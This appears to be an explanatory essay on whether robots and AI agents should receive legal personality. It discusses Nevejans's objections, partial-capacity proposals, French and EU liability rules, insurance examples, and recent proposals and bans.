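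If pulling the strings means guiding each step, her premise is out of date. An AI agent could compare flour suppliers, negotiate a price, place the order and pay the invoice while the baker slept. The contract would still be the bakery's, because the bakery had put the agent to work on its behalf.

Legal authority does not depend on competence, so an incompetent director can sign contracts for the bakery that a brilliant outside accountant cannot. Similarly, in Bayern's scheme, a simple program that ran vending machines could govern a company, provided that the operating agreement gave legal effect to its output. The agent that buys the flour is far more capable than that program but has less legal power, since the baker can switch it off or cancel its access to the account.

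Better agents do remove a practical obstacle. LoPucki expected a company run by a simple algorithm to last only until circumstances changed in a way it could not handle, and Bayern noted that a fully autonomous company would have to know when to hire a lawyer. An agent that can adapt to new circumstances and recognize when it needs a lawyer makes Bayern's company a practical possibility, but company law still determines whether anyone may set one up.

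Skill at long tasks also does not satisfy the exception in Nevejans's 2017 article. A chatbot can already produce a fluent request for legal rights if a user prompts it to. Nevejans would want to know whether the chatbot was asking in its own interest, and she could not determine this from the request alone.

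## A new status made for robots, and who pays for damage without one

Nevejans and her co-signatories argue in the open letter that a robot's legal status cannot be modelled on that of a human being, a company or a trust. The letter's conclusion that a robot should have no legal personality of any kind does not follow from these three arguments. Parliament had asked about a legal personality "specific to robots" (59(f), in UP' Magazine's translation), and legislators could accept all three arguments and still write a statute creating one without copying any of these models.

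The signatories condemn the whole idea as "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (English text quoted by Euronews, 2018), but they give no reason that would apply to a new status. Nevejans gave one in her 2016 study, where she warned that a new type of person would send a "strong signal", which could revive the fear of artificial beings and call Europe's humanist foundations into question. Like her fear of blurring the line between human and machine, this warning is about how people would react to calling a robot a person. Legislators could avoid much of that reaction by choosing another word.

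Nevejans's main objection to creating a new status for robots is that it is unnecessary, because victims can get compensation without it. Whether she is right depends on what such a status could add.

### What a purpose-made status could contain

In *A Theory of Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2019) treats legal personality as a bundle of separate elements. Some protect the holder, such as the right not to be owned. Some let the holder act, such as the power to make contracts, and others impose burdens, such as the duty to pay damages. A newborn baby has the protections but cannot sign a contract. On this view, legislators could give an AI system a few commercial powers without deciding whether it matters for its own sake.

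International law has worked this way since at least 1949, when the International Court of Justice advised that the United Nations could bring a claim against a state. The court held that the UN was an international person with rights that depended on its purposes, but that it was not a state and did not have all of a state's rights. Roman slavery is a much older example. *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (Pizzetti, 2025) recounts that Roman law generally treated slaves as things, yet they could perform some acts with legal effect, such as spending a limited fund of their own.

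Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, applied the idea to software in *Digital Personhood?* (2018). He rejects full legal personality for software agents and proposes partial legal capacity, limited to the role an agent plays. An agent could make contracts on behalf of the person or company using it. If it made a wrongful decision, its user would be liable even if the user had done nothing wrong, much as an employer is liable for an employee.

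Under Teubner's scheme, the bakery would have to pay the cyclist if its van overtook her in a way that would be careless in a human driver. She would not have to prove that anyone at the bakery had been careless. The letter's objections to the first two models do not apply, because the van would need no money or human rights and the bakery would stand behind it. The arrangement would also give the cyclist a claim she might otherwise lack, so it has a purpose, contrary to Nevejans's view that any robot personality with a human behind it must be pointless.

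Wagner (2019), in *Robot, Inc*, considers making robots themselves liable. He argues that AI unsettles the division of responsibility between those who make and supply a machine and those who own and use it. If one firm builds a self-driving van, another writes its software and a third supplies the maps, a cyclist it hits may not know whom to sue. Making the robot a legal entity would give her a single defendant and leave the firms to divide the bill. Wagner recognises that this works only if somebody funds or insures the entity, since a robot without assets can't pay damages and has nothing to lose by being held liable.

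Pizzetti avoids the word "person" and proposes a category between persons and objects, "legal agentivity". It would recognise that an advanced robot can act in legal transactions although it remains a product. Personhood, which has equal dignity at its core, would stay reserved for human beings.

Belgium has already created a category of this kind for animals. Bochon and Hubin (2022), in *La nécessité de créer un nouveau régime ?*, explain that the country's new civil code separates animals from both persons and things. The category gives animals no rights but emphasises people's duties towards them, and the rules on physical things still apply. Robots do not fit this category, because the code describes animals as having feelings and biological needs.

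A new status would also need a rule for which robots qualify. In the 2016 study, Nevejans warned that if autonomous robots had their own liability rules, the parties to a lawsuit would argue about which rules applied. Courts would have to appoint an expert to examine the machine, making cases slower and more expensive. She preferred the same rules for all robots. An electronic personality reserved for "the most sophisticated" robots would cause the same problem, because a judge would have to decide whether the van was sophisticated enough before the cyclist could sue it. Legislators could prevent this by making the status depend on registration, as they do for companies.

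### The mower and the child

Nevejans's case against the need for a new status rests mainly on French liability law. Her 2017 article imagines a robot mower that leaves its cutting area and injures a child, which neither the manufacturer nor the user wanted. Nevejans disputes Parliament's claim that learning robots are partly unpredictable. She argues that the mower's behaviour is abnormal but not unpredictable, because people can easily foresee that a mower might stray. She reserves "unpredictable" for behaviour that nobody could have imagined, even as a danger.

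The child's family could first sue the manufacturer. Under France's version of the 1985 product liability directive, a producer is liable without fault for defects in a robot's hardware or software, whether or not the victim bought the robot. The family's hardest task would be proving the defect, because French courts distinguish between dangerous and defective products, and a mower is not defective just because its blades are dangerous. This one would be defective if, for example, it could not perceive its surroundings properly, or if the manufacturer had not warned buyers about a danger.

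If the mower had no defect, the family could sue its keeper, meaning the person who has the use, direction and control of it. Article 1242 of the French civil code makes the keeper of a thing liable for the damage it causes, even if the keeper was not at fault. Courts presume the owner is the keeper. They have applied the rule to escalators, lifts and automatic shop doors, so it does not matter that nobody was holding the mower.

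Control is a harder question, because the owner of an autonomous mower may be asleep while it works. Nevejans compares the mower to a thrown object. The thrower remains the object's keeper while it is in the air because they chose its path. Courts could similarly decide, without a new law, that whoever gives a robot a task remains its keeper while the robot carries it out.

She also considers copying the rule on animals. Under Article 1243, the owner of a dog is liable for the damage it does even after it has escaped, and the owner of a runaway robot could be liable in the same way. Legislators would have to extend the rule, because it mentions only animals. Bochon and Hubin report that Belgian lawyers interpret their own version just as narrowly, so it would not apply even to a robot shaped like a dog.

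Nevejans would make the manufacturer pay for damage caused by robots that really are unpredictable. She argues that EU machinery rules already prohibit the sale of dangerously unpredictable robots, and that courts should treat such unpredictability as a safety defect. The manufacturer profits from the robot and can limit the risk at the design stage, whereas the user can do nothing about it. Her only exception is for unpredictable robots whose benefits no other technology can match, and only after society has weighed those benefits against the risks.

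French law lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time of sale did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Nevejans mentions this defence but does not connect it with unpredictable robots. The stranger a robot's behaviour, the easier the defence seems to establish. She could reply that the defect is the robot's capacity to develop dangerous behaviour, which the manufacturer knew about when it sold a machine that learns. This is a good reply, but it would defeat the defence only if a court accepted it.

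Her solution also depends on where the accident happens. English law, for instance, has no general rule that makes the keeper of a thing liable without fault. The solution covers only physical machines, because she excludes software agents from her definition of a robot. If the AI agent that buys the bakery's flour ordered a hundred tonnes by mistake, the loss would be purely financial. Product liability covers injury and damaged property but not losses like this, so the bakery and its supplier would have to rely mainly on contract law. Teubner's partial legal capacity would be most useful in such cases.

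When it is unclear which human should pay, Nevejans would use default rules. In the 2016 study, she discusses a demonstration robot that several shops hire in turn. If the robot causes damage because of something it learned, there may be no way to tell which shop taught it. Nevejans would hold the company that hires out the robot liable unless there is evidence against someone else. For robots with open-source software, she would generally hold liable whoever programmed the application that led to the damage. She also agreed with the draft report that victims should not get less compensation because a machine caused the harm.

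### A robot with €50,000

In the same study, Nevejans called insurance, perhaps combined with a compensation fund, "far more effective" for victims than legal personality. A year later she considered extending the French road accident law of 1985 to all autonomous robots. The user would owe compensation whenever their robot was involved in an accident, and special insurance would cover it. She thought this would protect victims very well but be too burdensome for many kinds of robot.

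These arrangements could determine whether a victim is fully compensated. For example, a delivery robot that is an electronic person with €50,000 of its own might injure a pedestrian whose losses come to €400,000.

| Who is liable | What the pedestrian receives | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The robot alone | €50,000 | The pedestrian bears €350,000 |
| The robot and its producer, in full | €400,000, if the pedestrian proves a defect and the producer can pay | The producer bears at least €350,000 |
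| The robot, with compulsory insurance for at least €400,000 | €400,000 | The insurer, and through premiums whoever pays for the policy |

If only the robot is liable, the pedestrian recovers an eighth of the loss, or less if the robot has already paid other victims. If the producer is fully liable, the robot's money matters only if the pedestrian cannot prove a defect or the producer is bankrupt. With insurance, the pedestrian would recover just as much if the policy were in the owner's name and the robot were not a person.

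The arrangement also affects the robot's safety. Suppose one robot in a hundred causes such an accident, and a redesign costing €1,000 per robot would prevent it. The expected damage is €4,000 per robot, so the redesign is worth the money. But if the producer only has to give each robot its €50,000, the producer's expected loss is €500 per robot, and it saves money by leaving the flaw in. A fully liable producer will make the change. With insurance, the result depends on whether insurers charge less for the safer model and whether buyers choose it for that reason.

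Nevejans suspects that robot liability would mainly serve manufacturers. The owner would have to insure the robot, as parents insure their children, and the manufacturer would escape the cost. Baeyaert likewise warns of moral hazard, because developers who could blame a legally recognised AI would have less reason to design and test it carefully. Bochon and Hubin report that Catelijne Muller, an expert who testified to a committee of the Belgian parliament, also thought legal personality would let owners avoid responsibility for machines they had lost control of.

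Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, an international organisation through which governments tried to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, and its creditors sued the member states. The House of Lords held in 1989 that the council was a separate legal person and that the states did not owe its debts. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners liable for its debts, but they rarely do, and the judges in the tin case found no rule that let them hold the member states liable in the same way.

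Still, adding a new defendant does not automatically release the others. The bakery's legal personality does not protect a van manufacturer that sold it faulty brakes. Nothing in 59(f) states that the robot's liability would replace anyone else's, though supporters gave some reason to suspect it would. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You’re Sorry*, Delvaux compared electronic personality to the standing of companies, which can limit liability as well as sue and be sued.

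Nevejans's own alternatives carry some of the same risk. The road accident model would also make the user buy the insurance. When she recommended insurance and a fund in 2016, she referred to options 31(a) to 31(e) as a group, and one of them would have limited the liability of manufacturers and others who paid into the fund. The law can protect manufacturers by capping or removing their liability, whether or not it creates an electronic person. Baeyaert therefore treats legal status and liability as separate questions. He would allow some AI systems limited recognition, provided that humans remained ultimately liable.

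### EU law since the letter

The Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies reached the same conclusion as Nevejans in November 2019. It reported that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause can and should be attributed to existing persons or bodies. It added that an electronic person would need its own assets for claims against it to be worth anything, which would in effect cap compensation. These reasons matched her views on need and money, but the group did not rely on her claims about human rights or about the people behind a company.

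Parliament abandoned its own idea on 20 October 2020. In a resolution on civil liability for AI, it said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It proposed making operators of high-risk systems liable without fault and requiring them to carry insurance. The proposal capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million, so the pedestrian in the example would have received the full €400,000.

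The Commission did not adopt that plan. In 2022 it proposed a narrower AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and, under certain conditions, let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. Baeyaert attributes the withdrawal to a lack of consensus among member states and to resistance from companies worried about innovation and lawsuits. The directive had never included electronic personhood, though he also sees the withdrawal as a turn away from that idea. The directive would have made it easier to sue people and companies, so withdrawing it removed some of the help that Nevejans's approach needs.

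The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, comes much closer to what Nevejans wanted. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which is almost the same rule Nevejans argued for in 2017.

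The directive also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If the bakery's van came onto the market in 2027, the cyclist could use these rules against its manufacturer. But the directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, and it keeps the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, although member states may exclude that defence.

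EU law therefore still does not recognize electronic persons. Pizzetti observes that it treats even the most advanced AI systems as products with different levels of risk.

### Proposals and bans since 2025

The question has returned outside the EU as AI systems have become more independent. Zevenbergen (2018) judged legal personality for AI premature but accepted that future conditions might justify it. The Law Commission of England and Wales took a similar position in *AI and the Law*, a discussion paper published in July 2025. The paper raised legal personality as a radical answer to cases in which an AI system causes harm and nobody is liable, but made no recommendation. It also warned that developers might use AI systems to shield themselves from liability, which worries Nevejans too. Unlike her, the commission treated the gap in liability as a serious problem, and it has more reason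 to do so under English law.

Some American legislators want to rule out legal personality for robots. Idaho and Utah banned it before 2025, in laws that also cover animals and parts of the natural environment. Those laws were aimed as much at the kind of status New Zealand gave the Whanganui River as at robots. An Ohio bill introduced in September 2025, House Bill 469, deals with AI alone. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property, running companies or marrying, and make owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause. Its sponsors share Nevejans's view that machines lack consciousness and her wish to keep humans liable. However, she would consider legal personality for a robot that turned out to have a mind of its own, and the bill contains no such exception.

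Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind take nearly the opposite approach in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). Like Kurki, they treat personhood as a bundle that societies can take apart, and they would give AIs parts of it to solve particular problems without first deciding whether an AI is conscious. For example, they think it would be easier to hold an AI agent to its contracts if the law recognised an "individual" that it could punish. They share Nevejans's concern for accountability but conclude that personhood can sometimes improve it.

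Their approach is most useful for an AI agent that keeps operating after its owner has disappeared or can no longer be identified. Nevejans's rules always hold a manufacturer or a keeper liable, but a victim of such an agent might find neither. A court could seize the agent's assets, much as admiralty courts arrest a ship to satisfy claims against it. But if the agent held only €50,000, a victim who had lost €400,000 would still need an insurer or a public fund to cover the rest.
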